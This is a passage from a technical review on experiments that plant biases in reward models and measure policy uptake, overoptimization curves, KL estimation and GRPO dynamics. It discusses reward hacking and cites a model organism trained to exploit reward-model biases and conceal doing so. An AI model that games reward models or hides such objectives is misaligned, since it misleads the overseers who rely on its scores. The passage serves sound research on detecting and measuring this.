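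- *Regressional*: the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, so some of the selection goes to the noise.
- *Extremal*: a relationship that holds in the training data fails further out. Longer answers may be better up to a point, for example, while the reward model keeps favouring length beyond it.
- *Causal*: the proxy rewards a feature that accompanies quality without producing it.
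- *Adversarial*: the policy actively manipulates the proxy, which they did not expect from models of that time.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" links the regressional part of overoptimization to α, as the gap between the slopes of proxy and gold reward, and attributes β mostly to extremal failures. It also estimates the benefit of retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons, so that k reward models each cover an equal part of the distance d. If the coefficients stay the same, this adds βd log k to the final gold reward but does not reduce the losses in α. A planted bias that is also present in the fresh comparisons would likewise survive retraining.

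A harmless planted bias is a regressional error. When gold reward and noise are both normal, Gao and colleagues show that the expected gold gain is the proxy gain multiplied by the gold reward's share of the total variance. The noise takes the rest. For a planted bonus b on a trait with starting rate p₀, the noise has variance b²p₀(1 − p₀), so its share is

b²p₀(1 − p₀) / [σ² + b²p₀(1 − p₀)].

This is also the bias's initial share of the KL budget, which was 4.5% in the earlier example with σ = b = 1 and a 5% starting rate. The trait's share rises and then falls, as it did there, whereas normal noise would keep a constant share because tilting doesn't change its variance.

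Whether gold reward can fall follows from one derivative. Write G for gold reward and r for proxy reward. Differentiating the ideal policy's average gold reward with respect to λ gives

rate of change of gold reward = Cov_λ(G, r),

the covariance of the two rewards among the current policy's responses. Gold reward falls exactly when, within the current policy, responses with higher proxy scores tend to be worse. If the trait is harmless and independent of quality, this covariance is σ², which is positive at every λ. KL also rises with λ, so gold reward never falls as KL grows.

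The biased policy's quality does grow more slowly at first. In the same example, its shortfall against a control at equal KL reaches about 0.44 standard deviations near λ = 5, then shrinks to 0.30 by λ = 10. This early slowdown is enough to distort a curve fit. The ratio R/d drops from 1.38 at the start to 1.29 at d = 3.1, then climbs back toward 1.41. Fitting the best-of-N formula to the first two of those values gives β = 0.03 and predicts a peak at roughly 500 nats that never occurs.

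Some reward-model errors do no damage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy adding the same constant to every gold score ranks responses perfectly, so best-of-N can't lower gold reward however large N is. A rising gold curve, though, is poor evidence that a reward model has no harmful bias. Luo and colleagues emphasize that their robots' task success could rise while one specific failure became more common.

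### A costly trait can cause a temporary dip

Now let the trait lower gold reward by c, and suppose that the reward model misses this cost. Then G = q − cT and r = q + bT, and the covariance becomes

σ² − c · b · p(1 − p).

Gold reward falls only while c · b · p(1 − p) is greater than σ². Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, it can fall only if cb exceeds 4σ². With b = σ, the trait would have to lower quality by more than four standard deviations. With b = 2σ, a reduction of more than two is enough. If the reward model penalizes part of this reduction, b is the net bonus that remains.

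The next table shows a case with a visible dip, using σ = 1, b = 2, c = 3 and a starting rate of 5%. The control has no bonus, so its trait rate stays at 5%.

| λ | Trait rate | KL (nats) | Gold gain, biased policy | Gold gain, control at the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 21% | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.97 |
| 1.5 | 51% | 2.0 | 0.11 | 2.00 |
| 2.1 | 78% | 4.0 | −0.08 | 2.84 |
| 3 | 96% | 7.2 | 0.28 | 3.79 |
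| 4 | 99% | 10.9 | 1.17 | 4.68 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 15.5 | 2.15 | 5.57 |

Gold reward falls while the trait spreads from 21% to 79% of responses. It then recovers because the penalty from the trait has almost stopped growing while quality keeps improving, and at about 7.4 nats it passes its earlier peak. An experimenter who stopped at 4 nats would see what looks like ordinary overoptimization. Even after the recovery, the biased policy scores below the control at equal KL, and the gap eventually settles at c(1 − p₀), or 2.85. This harm is visible in the comparison with the control from the first row of the table, well before gold reward starts to fall.

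Other shapes are possible. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four for methods such as best-of-N: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, immediate decline, and a fall followed by a rise, which they call reward grokking. The example would follow the last shape if the trait started at 30%, because gold reward would start falling immediately.

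They also state a theorem that a bounded gold reward has at most one turning point, under conditions that cover the exponential tilt. The example in the table has two turning points. Capping quality at ten standard deviations from its mean would make gold reward bounded and hardly change the numbers, so the theorem can't hold as stated. Its proof applies a result about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with the strength of optimization. An experimenter therefore can't use the theorem to conclude that gold reward will keep falling after its first peak.

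The recovery depends on quality continuing to improve. In the toy model it improves without limit, but the bound of Aouad and colleagues suggests that a real reward model runs out of useful information at about log(2ρM) nats. With 90,000 comparisons, that is about 12 nats if every response is relevant to every prompt, and less otherwise. A trait that spreads mainly after that point could lower gold reward permanently.

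### Lasting declines and heavy tails

Long declines are common in practice. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a case in which the training reward came from rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a response should meet. On medical questions unlike those used in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined through step 600 while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. Neither gold score recovered within the run, though a longer run might have shown a recovery.

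If quality is still improving, an independent trait with a constant bonus can't explain a lasting decline. Something else must make the responses with the highest proxy scores worse than those just below them, which suggests what Gao and colleagues call extremal failures. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) reach a similar conclusion from theory in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They prove that if true quality has no upper limit, the reward model's error is independent of it, and neither has a heavy tail, then weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit. Since the gold reward fell in the original experiments, they suggest that the errors there depended on quality.

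That dependence can be subtle, because a reward model can be unbiased at every quality level and still cause quality to decline. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but it has a variance of 4 for responses within one standard deviation of average quality and is zero for the rest. Keeping only responses with a proxy score above 1 gives an average quality of 0.74. Raising the threshold to 3 lowers that average to 0.34, because most responses that score above 3 are close to average in quality and have a large positive error.

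The tilted policy of the previous section doesn't exist when the proxy reward has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The average of exp(λr) is then infinite for every positive λ. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can in this case reach any average proxy reward with as little KL divergence as desired. Suppose the chance of a score above x is 1/x³. A policy that puts 0.1% of its probability on responses scoring above 10,000 raises its average reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.02 nats. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require 50 nats. The other 99.9% of responses are essentially unchanged, so gold reward need not improve.

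Ordinary reward models show little sign of heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to score 16,000 responses from a Llama model, and the scores looked roughly normal. A direct search found token sequences with higher scores, but they were extremely improbable. Using the best one in 1% of responses would increase KL divergence by 13 nats and the average reward by only about 0.02. Kwa and colleagues could not rule out that stronger searches would find heavier tails, or that the reward models of Gao and colleagues had heavy-tailed errors.

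In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) made proxy rewards artificially heavy-tailed by raising the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on these rewards with GRPO and a KL penalty. As KL grew, gold scores from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. The transformation leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, so best-of-N would have picked the same responses without it. The same ranking errors can therefore do much more damage in reinforcement learning, where the size of the score matters too. Replacing KL with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in a response's probability more heavily, reduced the problem.

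A planted bonus of fixed size can't create a heavy tail. A bias that the reward model learns from data might create one if a few responses get an enormous bonus. The reward model's other errors could also be heavy-tailed. Plotting the highest scores from the reference policy is an easy first check for a heavy tail, although ordinary sampling can miss very rare responses. Capping the reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but it can also keep the policy from fully adopting the bias, as with the judge that marks out of ten.

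## Setting up the experiment: the bias, the controls and the measurements

The logistic prediction and the overoptimization curves both depend on quantities the experimenter must set or measure: the bias strength b, the starting rate of the trait, the spread of the other scores and the KL divergence. A mistake in any of them can make a curve look like saturation or acceleration, and most such mistakes can't be fixed after the runs finish.

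### Planting the bias

Experimenters can set b exactly by adding the bonus directly to the score. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) did this with two AI judges in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One judge graded each response against a rubric on a scale from 0 to 1. The other checked only whether the response had a target trait, such as certain words or a passage of self-praise. The training reward was the grade, plus b if the trait was present. Most runs used b = 0.5. Because the bonus was added after grading, a response with full marks could still receive it.

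This design also gives a gold reward at every step, since the clean grade is logged separately. That grade contains errors. When two of the researchers graded a sample of responses by hand, their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average, about a fifth of the bonus. The detecting judge also makes errors, and training may favour responses that it misclassifies, so it is safer to measure uptake with a different detector, as Wang, Hao and colleagues did with fixed text patterns.

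A more realistic method is to plant the bias in the comparisons and let the reward model learn it. If two responses are otherwise equal, labelling the one with the trait as better 73% of the time plants a bias of b = 1. For unequal responses, the experimenter can add b to the gold score of any response with the trait, then draw the label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability. The random draw matters because always labelling the higher-scoring response as better, as Gao and colleagues did, records which score is higher but not by how much, which leaves the size of b undetermined.

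In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) planted a small bias in simulated user feedback to test whether an outside auditor could tell that a company had trained on its users' documents. They put a random marker into 1% of the documents and made approval slightly more likely for responses containing a meaningless sequence, such as a string of capitals, but only when the marker was present. The probability of approval was normally 0.4 or 0.6, and the bias changed it by at most 0.1. A reward model that fitted these probabilities exactly would score the sequence about 0.4 higher with the marker than without it. The measured gaps on two datasets were 0.48 and 0.53.

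The learned bias is often harder to predict. Hahm and colleagues mixed pairs that favoured the word "AI" into ordinary comparisons, and a 5% share was enough to amplify the word about as much as their original biased dataset did. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that a systematic labelling bias may be concentrated in one class of prompts, in which case the average b combines a large bonus on some prompts with no bonus on others.

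Even the sign of b can differ from what the label counts suggest. Shapira and colleagues show that, if a reward model can fit the labels exactly, the sign of its mean reward gap depends on an average over pairs in which only one response has the trait. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap for each pair is the log-odds that labellers prefer the response with the trait. Suppose they choose that response 65% of the time in four-fifths of the pairs and 1% of the time in the rest. Responses with the trait then win 52% of all comparisons, but their average log-odds are −0.42, so the reward model penalizes the trait on average.

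An experimenter can also fine-tune a finished reward model on pairs in which the response with the trait is preferred, and stop when b reaches the target. This may change the model's other preferences too. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) compared an open reward model with a version whose training also included 160,800 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. The estimated bonus for harmless text rose from −0.85 to 2.09, as intended, but the bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

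Telling an AI judge to prefer the trait is the easiest way to plant the bias, but it gives the least control. The instruction doesn't set a value for b, so b can only be measured afterwards. The judge may also favor the trait more in weak answers than in strong ones, especially on a capped scale. The cleanest design is two runs whose judges differ only in this instruction.

### A worked case: Anthropic's planted-bias models

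Anthropic instead planted biases in the policy's knowledge of its reward. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach the model to exploit these biases and hide that it did so.

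Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated this with Llama 3.3 70B, using DPO instead of reinforcement learning. After training on the documents, the model wrote six responses to each prompt, four of them under instructions to maximize the reward model's score. A classifier listed which of 51 biases were applicable to each response and which the response had applied. The reward was the number of biases on both lists. DPO then trained the model to prefer the two highest-scoring responses to the two lowest. Sheshadri and colleagues held out five biases by removing every example in which any of them was applicable or applied.

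The most important result for an uptake experiment is that the model also exploited the held-out biases more often after preference training, although that training had never rewarded them. The documents had described those biases, so the model could apply a general lesson about how to score well with reward models. When a model has such knowledge, its uptake of a trait doesn't show that the bonus for that trait caused it. The right baseline is the checkpoint after training on the documents and before preference training, and Sheshadri and colleagues reported this baseline.

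A held-out trait isn't necessarily a neutral comparison either. Supervised fine-tuning on the high-reward responses alone lowered exploitation of the held-out biases below that baseline. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their filter missed examples where a held-out bias was applicable but not applied, which would have taught the model not to apply it.

The replication can't provide a curve against b. Every bias adds exactly 1 to the count, but DPO uses only the order of the two responses, so a lead of one bias counts the same as a lead of five. The reward also contains no term for quality. Each bias obviously applied to the prompts used to evaluate it (one test of the chocolate bias asked for a traditional Caesar dressing), so the measured rates are probably much higher than they would be in ordinary use.

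### Verifying b in the reward model

Whatever the source of the bias, experimenters need to measure its strength before training any policy. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, define bias strength as the average difference in reward between two versions of a response, one with the trait and one without. A language model produces the versions by making the smallest edit that adds or removes the trait. Because each model edits text differently, they used three from different companies and pooled the results.

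Matched pairs estimate b, which is narrower than the reward tilt measured from ordinary samples, and an experimenter needs both numbers. The four outside reward models that Hahm and colleagues tried all scored the version without "AI" higher in matched pairs, but among the starting policy's own samples they gave higher scores to responses with the word. A large gap between the two numbers suggests that quality and the trait are correlated.

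The effect of the bonus b depends on how much the other scores vary, so b is best reported in units of their standard deviation among responses to the same prompt. To estimate this standard deviation, one can sample perhaps 16 responses per prompt from the starting policy, score them without the bonus, average the within-prompt variances and take the square root. Variation between prompts is excluded because the policy doesn't choose its prompts. If the standard deviation is 0.2, a bonus of 0.5 is 2.5 standard deviations, which is a very large bias. If it is 1, the same bonus is half a standard deviation, which is moderate.

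Reporting how much the bonus varies from pair to pair is also useful, because a varying bonus can make uptake accelerate even in log-odds. Part of that variation comes from the rewriting. The experimenter can estimate this part with a second set of edits that leaves the trait unchanged, then subtract the variance those edits produce. Repeating the whole measurement on responses from the trained policy also helps, because a learned b may be quite different on text unlike the original comparisons. For instance, a response that repeats the keyword ten times might earn ten bonuses.

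### Finding the biases nobody planted

Every reward model trained on real preferences has other biases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues measured five high-quality reward models and found persistent problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence, and preferences for the style of particular models and for the order of answers. A control run removes the effect of such a bias if the bias acts equally in both runs, but not if the planted trait also changes the feature that the bias rewards. For example, a bonus for self-praise also makes responses longer, so a reward model that rewards length would add to b.

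For suspected biases, regression is a good first check. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label each text for 19 features, then fitted

reward = prompt effect + sum of (weight × feature) + error.

The prompt effect accounts for differences between prompts, and each weight estimates the bonus for one feature with the others held constant. The regression leaves out features that the others predict too well, because it can't separate their effects. The weights are still correlations, so any large weight is worth checking with a matched-pair test.

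To find unsuspected biases, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy showed a language model sampled responses with their rewards and asked it to propose traits that might explain the scores. They tested each proposed trait on matched pairs, kept those that the reward model favoured and a strong AI judge did not, and asked the language model for variations on these. Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, favoured triple spaces between words in responses to questions about politics. On questions about invented events, it gave responses with hallucinated details an average bonus of 2.5. Some biases appeared only on certain prompts. For example, the model favoured lists in how-to guides but not in general.

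They also tested the search by adding a known bonus to one copy of a reward model and subtracting it from another. The search usually proposed the right trait, even with a lot of added noise, but it did worse when nearly all or almost none of the sampled responses had the trait. It is therefore likely to miss a bias toward something the starting policy rarely does. Such a bias could appear late in training and look like a delayed effect of the planted one.

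### Control runs

A full design has four kinds of run, with the same prompts, hyperparameters and set of random seeds.

| Run | Training reward | What comparing it with the biased run removes or shows |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | q + b if the trait is present | – |
| Unbiased | q | Removes uptake from quality, unplanned biases and drift |
| Reversed | q − b if the trait is present | Removes effects of the bonus that don't depend on its sign |
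| Bias only | shuffled q + b if the trait is present | Shows whether the quality signal helps or hinders uptake |

The experiment needs an unbiased run as a control. If the bias comes from comparison data, the control's reward model should train on the same responses, with labels drawn as if b were zero. Chen and colleagues' main comparison was looser because their control policies trained without any documents, so the two groups differed in more than the bias. They addressed this with further runs that included documents but no planted sequences, and the measured effect in those runs was close to zero.

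A starting policy without the bias matters as much. Hahm and colleagues saw "AI" reach 100% in a policy that already associated the word with quality. They later took two models without that association and trained them against reward models that had learned the bias. The rate rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in a Qwen model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in a Llama model. As a control, they used best-of-N with an unbiased reward model instead of a training run, and it didn't raise the rate. The smaller rises suggest that much of the original rise came from the starting policy, but the models also differed in size, and the smaller figures are from the checkpoints with the best win rate, not from the end of training.

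Adding any bonus also changes the spread of the rewards, and therefore the size of the updates. The reversed run has the same side effect but pushes the trait the other way. In the logistic model, the biased and reversed runs lie λb above and below the control in log-odds, so half the distance between them estimates λb. The comparison has to use log-odds because the two effects look unequal in percentage points. For example, a trait that starts at 5% rises to 12.5% when λb = 1 and falls to 1.9% when λb = −1. If the trait starts much rarer than 5%, the reversed run has almost no occurrences to remove.

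The bias-only run tests whether the quality term interferes with learning the trait. In the logistic model, the quality term has no effect on the trait rate at a given λ, so a difference between the runs with and without it means that quality and the trait are correlated or that training falls short of the ideal. Under GRPO, deleting q would invalidate the comparison because b would then cancel out of the advantages. Shuffling the quality scores among the responses in each group avoids this, since it keeps the spread of the scores but removes the information about which responses are better.

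### Measuring the trait

The starting rate needs more samples than any later measurement because the whole prediction depends on it. If 1,000 responses contain no example of the trait, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At a rate of 0.1%, fewer than 1% of GRPO groups of eight contain an example to reward. In two of the eight settings that Wang, Hao and colleagues tried, the policy never took up the trait, and they suspect that it was too rare. A trait can also be rare because the model is bad at producing it. When they asked their 4-billion-parameter model outright for each trait, it produced the keywords 100% of the time but a rigid format only 66% of the time.

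The rate should cover all responses, not only the high-scoring ones. Wang, Hao and colleagues tracked the trait among responses with a biased score of at least 0.99 to find when reward hacking began. That suits their purpose but exaggerates uptake, because the bonus lifts responses with the trait into the group. Suppose 5% of responses have the trait, 10% of all responses have a clean score of at least 0.99, and 50% have at least 0.49. With a bonus of b = 0.5, the trait's share of the high-scoring group is already 21%. Their other signal, the average gap between biased and clean reward, avoids this problem because dividing it by b gives the rate across all responses.

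Log-probabilities are far more sensitive than counts to very small effects. Chen and colleagues fed the policy the beginning of a reference answer and measured the log-probability of the planted sequence at the point where it would appear, with and without the marker in the document. The average difference after training was about 0.08 nats on one dataset and 0.12 on the other. A shift of 0.08 nats would raise a probability of 1% to about 1.08%, and detecting that by counting would take more than 200,000 responses per run.

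A log-probability measures uptake for only one exact wording at one position, after an opening that the trained policy might no longer write. A sequence can also gain several nats and still be too improbable for any user to see. Log-probabilities are therefore best used for the first part of the curve, then replaced by counts once the trait appears regularly.

Chen and colleagues describe the policy as reflecting 17–23% of the reward model's bias. That ratio divides nats by reward units, and in the ideal policy λ converts between the two. Their penalty coefficients of 0.04 and 0.01 correspond to λ = 25 and λ = 100, so a reward gap of 0.48 would move the ideal policy by roughly 12 nats or more while the sequence remains rare. The trained policies had covered less than 1% of that distance, probably because they trained for only one pass through the data. The ratio therefore depends more on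 the length of training than on a fixed loss between reward model and policy.

The choice of prompts can hide or inflate uptake. If the bias acts on only a tenth of the prompts, a 30-point rise on those prompts appears as a 3-point rise overall. Hahm and colleagues' starting policy used "AI" in 42.4% of responses to prompts containing "can you" and in 11.8% of responses to the rest, so they had to report the two separately. At least one evaluation set should come from the training distribution and another from outside it, and neither should contain material used to train the reward model or the policy. For this reason, Chen and colleagues split their data so that no document appeared in more than one stage.

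Checkpoints should be dense early on, when the rate can change severalfold within a few steps. In the six settings where Wang, Hao and colleagues saw uptake, it began anywhere between step 68 and step 478, so any fixed schedule may miss the onset. Logging the trait in the training responses at every step adds almost no overhead and shows which steps to examine more closely. The saved checkpoints can then be used for the held-out measurements.

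### Estimating KL

Training code has more than one way to estimate KL from sampled responses. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, examine the two most common estimators. Let s be a token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current one. For each token,

K1 = −ln s and K3 = s − 1 − ln s.

Summing K1 or K3 over the tokens of each response and averaging over responses gives an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence if the responses come from the current policy. K1 is often negative for single tokens, but K3 never is. K3 is popular because it usually has the lower variance.

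At high uptake this advantage can disappear. In the earlier example of the word "overall", we look only at whether a response contains the word, with a reference rate of 10%. When the policy reaches 50%, the true KL is 0.51 nats, and the standard deviation of a single sample is 1.10 for K1 and 0.30 for K3. When it reaches 99.9%, the true KL is 2.29 nats, but the standard deviations are 0.29 for K1 and 28 for K3. Nearly all of K3's variance comes from the one response in a thousand without the word, for which K3 is 892. Nine out of ten batches of 100 responses contain no such response, and in those batches K3 averages 1.40 nats and K1 averages 2.30. Plotting uptake against K3 would then shift the upper end of the curve to the left and make the final rise look too steep. Logging both estimators is an easy safeguard.

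An estimator that measures KL correctly can still be the wrong penalty. Shah and colleagues show that K1 gives the correct gradient when the code subtracts it from the reward. When K1 is in the loss instead, its average gradient is zero, so it doesn't restrain the policy. GRPO normally puts K3 in the loss. Its average gradient at each token is then the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(reference ‖ policy), so the logistic prediction doesn't apply to those runs. In experiments on mathematics problems, training was stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss. It was often unstable with K1 in the loss, and it collapsed with K3 in the reward.

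The measurement should use fresh responses from each checkpoint, sampled at the same temperature the code uses to compute the probabilities. Responses from an older version of the policy bias both estimators, especially when generation runs many updates behind training.

The formulas use total KL per response, which depends on length. At 0.01 nats per token, a 500-token response has a KL of 5 nats and a 1,000-token response has 10. If the planted trait makes responses longer, the biased run will have a higher total KL than the control even if its KL per token is no higher, so the log should include total KL, KL per token and average response length. KL and uptake should also be measured on the same prompts. When a bias acts on only a few prompts, average KL over all prompts can be tiny even though the policy has changed a lot on those few.

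### How many responses and how many runs

Suppose the control policy shows the trait in 5% of responses and the experiment should detect a rise to 8%. With a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the number of independent responses needed from each policy is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.03² ≈ 1,060.

A 90% chance of detecting the rise requires about 1,410 prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues used only 100 prompts per bias, and with that many the rate would have to reach about 17% for a comparison to have the same 80% chance of detecting the rise. Hahm and colleagues used 500 prompts in their main evaluation. With 500, the rise from 11% to 15% in their clean Llama model is just short of statistically significant at the 5% level, while the rise from 10% to 21.4% in the Qwen model is clearly significant.

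Each policy needs more responses if several come from the same prompt, because those responses aren't independent. If m responses per prompt have a correlation of c, the total grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)c, so eight responses per prompt with c = 0.3 require about 3,280 responses instead of 1,060. Using more prompts with one response each is more efficient, as is giving both policies the same prompts. An imperfect detector also raises the number needed, because it shrinks the measured difference between the policies. If it finds 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 2% of the others, the measured rates are 6.4% and 9.0%, and each policy needs about 1,600 responses.

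This calculation compares only two policies, so it can't show that the bias caused the difference between them. Two runs with the same reward model and different seeds would also differ. Chen and colleagues trained 100 policies per dataset, half with the planted signal and half without. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the control policies, they detected 67% of the biased ones on one dataset and 60% on the other. The rest looked like controls, even with a sensitive measure and many evaluation prompts.

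If the trait rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, detecting a 3-point rise takes about six runs per arm, each with 1,060 responses. Even with unlimited responses per run, it would take about five runs per arm. A pilot with three or four unbiased runs gives a rough estimate of the seed variation, which the experimenter can use to decide how many values of b or λ the budget will cover.

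## Reading uptake against training steps

Training steps are the easiest measure of dose to record but the hardest to interpret. The logistic prediction gives uptake as a function of the optimization pressure λ, and the number of steps needed to reach a given λ depends on the algorithm, the penalty and how rare the trait is at the start. The same planted bias can therefore produce a slow start, a sudden rise or a plateau when uptake is plotted against steps.

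### From steps to optimization pressure

The simplest link between the two comes from natural gradient ascent, an idealized training method. It rescales each update so that the log-probability of every response changes in proportion to how far its reward is above average, however rare the response is. With a learning rate η and no penalty,

d log π(y)/dt = η · [r(y) − average r].

The average reward is the same for all responses to a prompt, so the log-odds between any two of them grow at a constant rate of η times their reward gap. After t steps the policy is exactly the exponential tilt with λ = ηt. The log-odds of a planted trait rise linearly, by ηbt after t steps. If quality is normally distributed, it contributes λ²σ²/2 to the KL divergence, which grows with the square of the number of steps.

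The idealized model's quadratic growth in KL matches the roughly quadratic growth that Gao and colleagues observed in PPO runs without a KL penalty. This match is weak evidence for the idealized model, because any policy that moves steadily in one direction has a distance d proportional to the number of steps, and therefore a quadratic KL, regardless of how individual traits change.

A penalty changes the curve, because the pull back toward the reference policy grows as the policy moves away. Let λ_max be one divided by the penalty coefficient. The pressure that training has actually reached after t steps is then

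λ(t) = λ_max · (1 − exp(−ηt/λ_max)).

The table applies both formulas to a trait that starts at 5%, with b = 1 and η = 0.01. The penalized run has λ_max = 3.

| Steps | λ without penalty | Trait rate | λ with penalty | Trait rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 13% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 300 | 3 | 51% | 1.9 | 26% |
| 500 | 5 | 89% | 2.4 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 99.9% | 2.9 | 49% |
| No limit | no limit | 100% | 3 | 51% |

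The penalized run levels off with half of the responses still free of the trait, even though more of the trait would still earn a higher reward. Two checks can distinguish this plateau from one caused by the bias itself. The first is whether quality stops improving at about the same time as the trait stops spreading, as happens under a penalty. A capped bonus can stop the trait's spread while the rest of the reward keeps rising. The second is to resume the run with a larger λ_max. If the trait rate rises again, the penalty was holding it back.

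Many runs end well below λ_max. With a penalty coefficient of 0.04, λ_max is 25, but 1,000 steps at the same learning rate would take λ only to 8.2. The final trait rate of such a run depends more on its length than on the penalty.

### Rare traits start slowly

Ordinary policy gradients lack the natural gradient's rescaling. Geodesic, an AI alignment research group, derives that when a policy chooses among a few options, the update to each option's score is the option's probability multiplied by its advantage. An option that the policy rarely tries therefore gets small updates even when its reward is high.

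Suppose the trait's rate p is controlled by a single adjustable number, its log-odds. The expected ordinary update then raises the log-odds by ηb · p(1 − p) per step, instead of by a constant ηb. Solving for the time to reach 50% gives the following values, in units of 1/(ηb).

| Starting rate | Natural gradient | Ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 25 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 108 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 1,013 |

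The learning rates of the two methods aren't comparable, so it is more useful to compare times within each column. Making the trait fifty times rarer a little more than doubles the time under the natural gradient and multiplies it by about 41 under the ordinary gradient. With the ordinary gradient, the delay for a very rare trait is close to 1/(ηb · p₀), which is inversely proportional to the starting rate p₀. A sevenfold difference in starting rates would therefore be enough to produce the sevenfold range of onset times in the rubric experiments of Wang, Hao and colleagues.

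The ordinary gradient also makes uptake accelerate in log-odds. The log-odds rise about five times faster when the rate reaches 50% than they did at the 5% start, even though b is constant and every response with the trait gets the same bonus. Acceleration in log-odds against steps is therefore not evidence that the bias is getting stronger. Plotting the log-odds against the λ implied by the gain in reward, as in the earlier method for runs without a penalty, is a better test. Real language models probably fall between the two columns, because their responses share parameters and their optimizers rescale updates in other ways.

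Geodesic's simulations give two more reasons to be cautious about runs that show no uptake. In one, an honest way of doing a task earned 0.8 on average and a hack earned 1. When the hack was initially rare, the policy learned the honest solution first. It moved toward the hack later, because the hack still earned 0.2 more than the average. A run stopped between those phases would have shown no uptake. In another simulation, two options had equal rewards and equal starting probabilities. With small batches and a high learning rate, chance differences in the first few samples determined which option each run moved toward. These are toy models with three options, so they show that such delays and splits can happen, but not how common they are in language models.

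### What GRPO can detect in a group

With GRPO, sampling also limits uptake, because a group in which no response has the trait gives no direct signal about the bonus. The table shows how often a group contains at least one response with the trait.

| Trait rate | Groups of 8 with the trait | Groups of 64 with the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 96% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |

Larger groups help less than the table suggests if the total number of responses stays the same. If a trait appears in 0.1% of responses, a step with 1,024 responses contains about one example on average, whether it has 128 groups of eight or 16 groups of 64. About 36% of steps contain no example. If the trait appears in 0.01% of responses, 90% of steps contain none.

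A single example may also push the policy in the wrong direction. Suppose one of eight responses has the trait and b is half a standard deviation of quality. That response scores below the group's average about 32% of the time because its quality is low, and the update then makes the trait less likely. This noise matters most at the start, when the trait is rare and a few unlucky groups can remove most of it. As a result, runs that differ only in their random seed have different onset times.

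Dividing by the group's reward spread cancels b entirely when the other scores are tied, and it also weakens a large bonus when they vary. Take a group of eight in which one response has the trait and the quality scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. The bonus raises that response's advantage relative to the others by about 1.9 when b = 0.5, 2.6 when b = 1 and 2.9 when b = 2. No bonus can raise it by more than about 3.0. Quadrupling b from 0.5 to 2 therefore makes the increase in advantage only about 1.5 times as large, so a sweep over b could wrongly suggest that the policy hardly responds to a stronger bias.

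The same division can make a weak bias grow quickly late in training. If b = 0.1 and the standard deviation of quality within a group falls from 0.4 to 0.1 as the responses become uniformly good, the signal for the trait grows almost fourfold, even though the reward model hasn't changed. Logging the average spread within groups at every step makes this easy to spot. An experimenter can also leave out the division. Geodesic notes that GRPO without it, and with one update per batch, is equivalent to RLOO, an older method that compares each response with the average of the others in its group.

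The overall scale of the reward may also have little effect on PPO runs. Gao and colleagues expected rescaling their rewards to have almost no effect on training, because their optimizer, Adam, adjusts for the size of the gradient. Without a KL penalty, doubling every score should then barely change the curve of uptake against steps, but doubling only b should change it noticeably.

### Step curves for planted biases

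The clearest curve under GRPO comes from an experiment on AI judges in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement with the user. For each value, they trained one 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with a judge that emphasized the value and another with a judge that favoured its opposite, much like the biased and reversed runs described earlier. A separate grader then measured how often each policy endorsed a claim it should have challenged.

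The gap between the two sets of policies was 0.34 percentage points at step 10, 1.07 at step 250, 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000. The gap at step 10 may be little more than noise. After that it grew roughly linearly, by 0.24 to 0.30 points per 100 steps. At step 1,000, all 20 policies trained to emphasize a value had a higher rate than their partners, averaging 39.9% compared with 36.9%.

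In log-odds, the final gap is only about 0.12. Nearly any smooth curve looks straight over such a small range, so we can't tell from this result whether uptake would later have levelled off or sped up. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had also searched for values likely to produce the effect. With 20 randomly chosen values, the gaps went in both directions.

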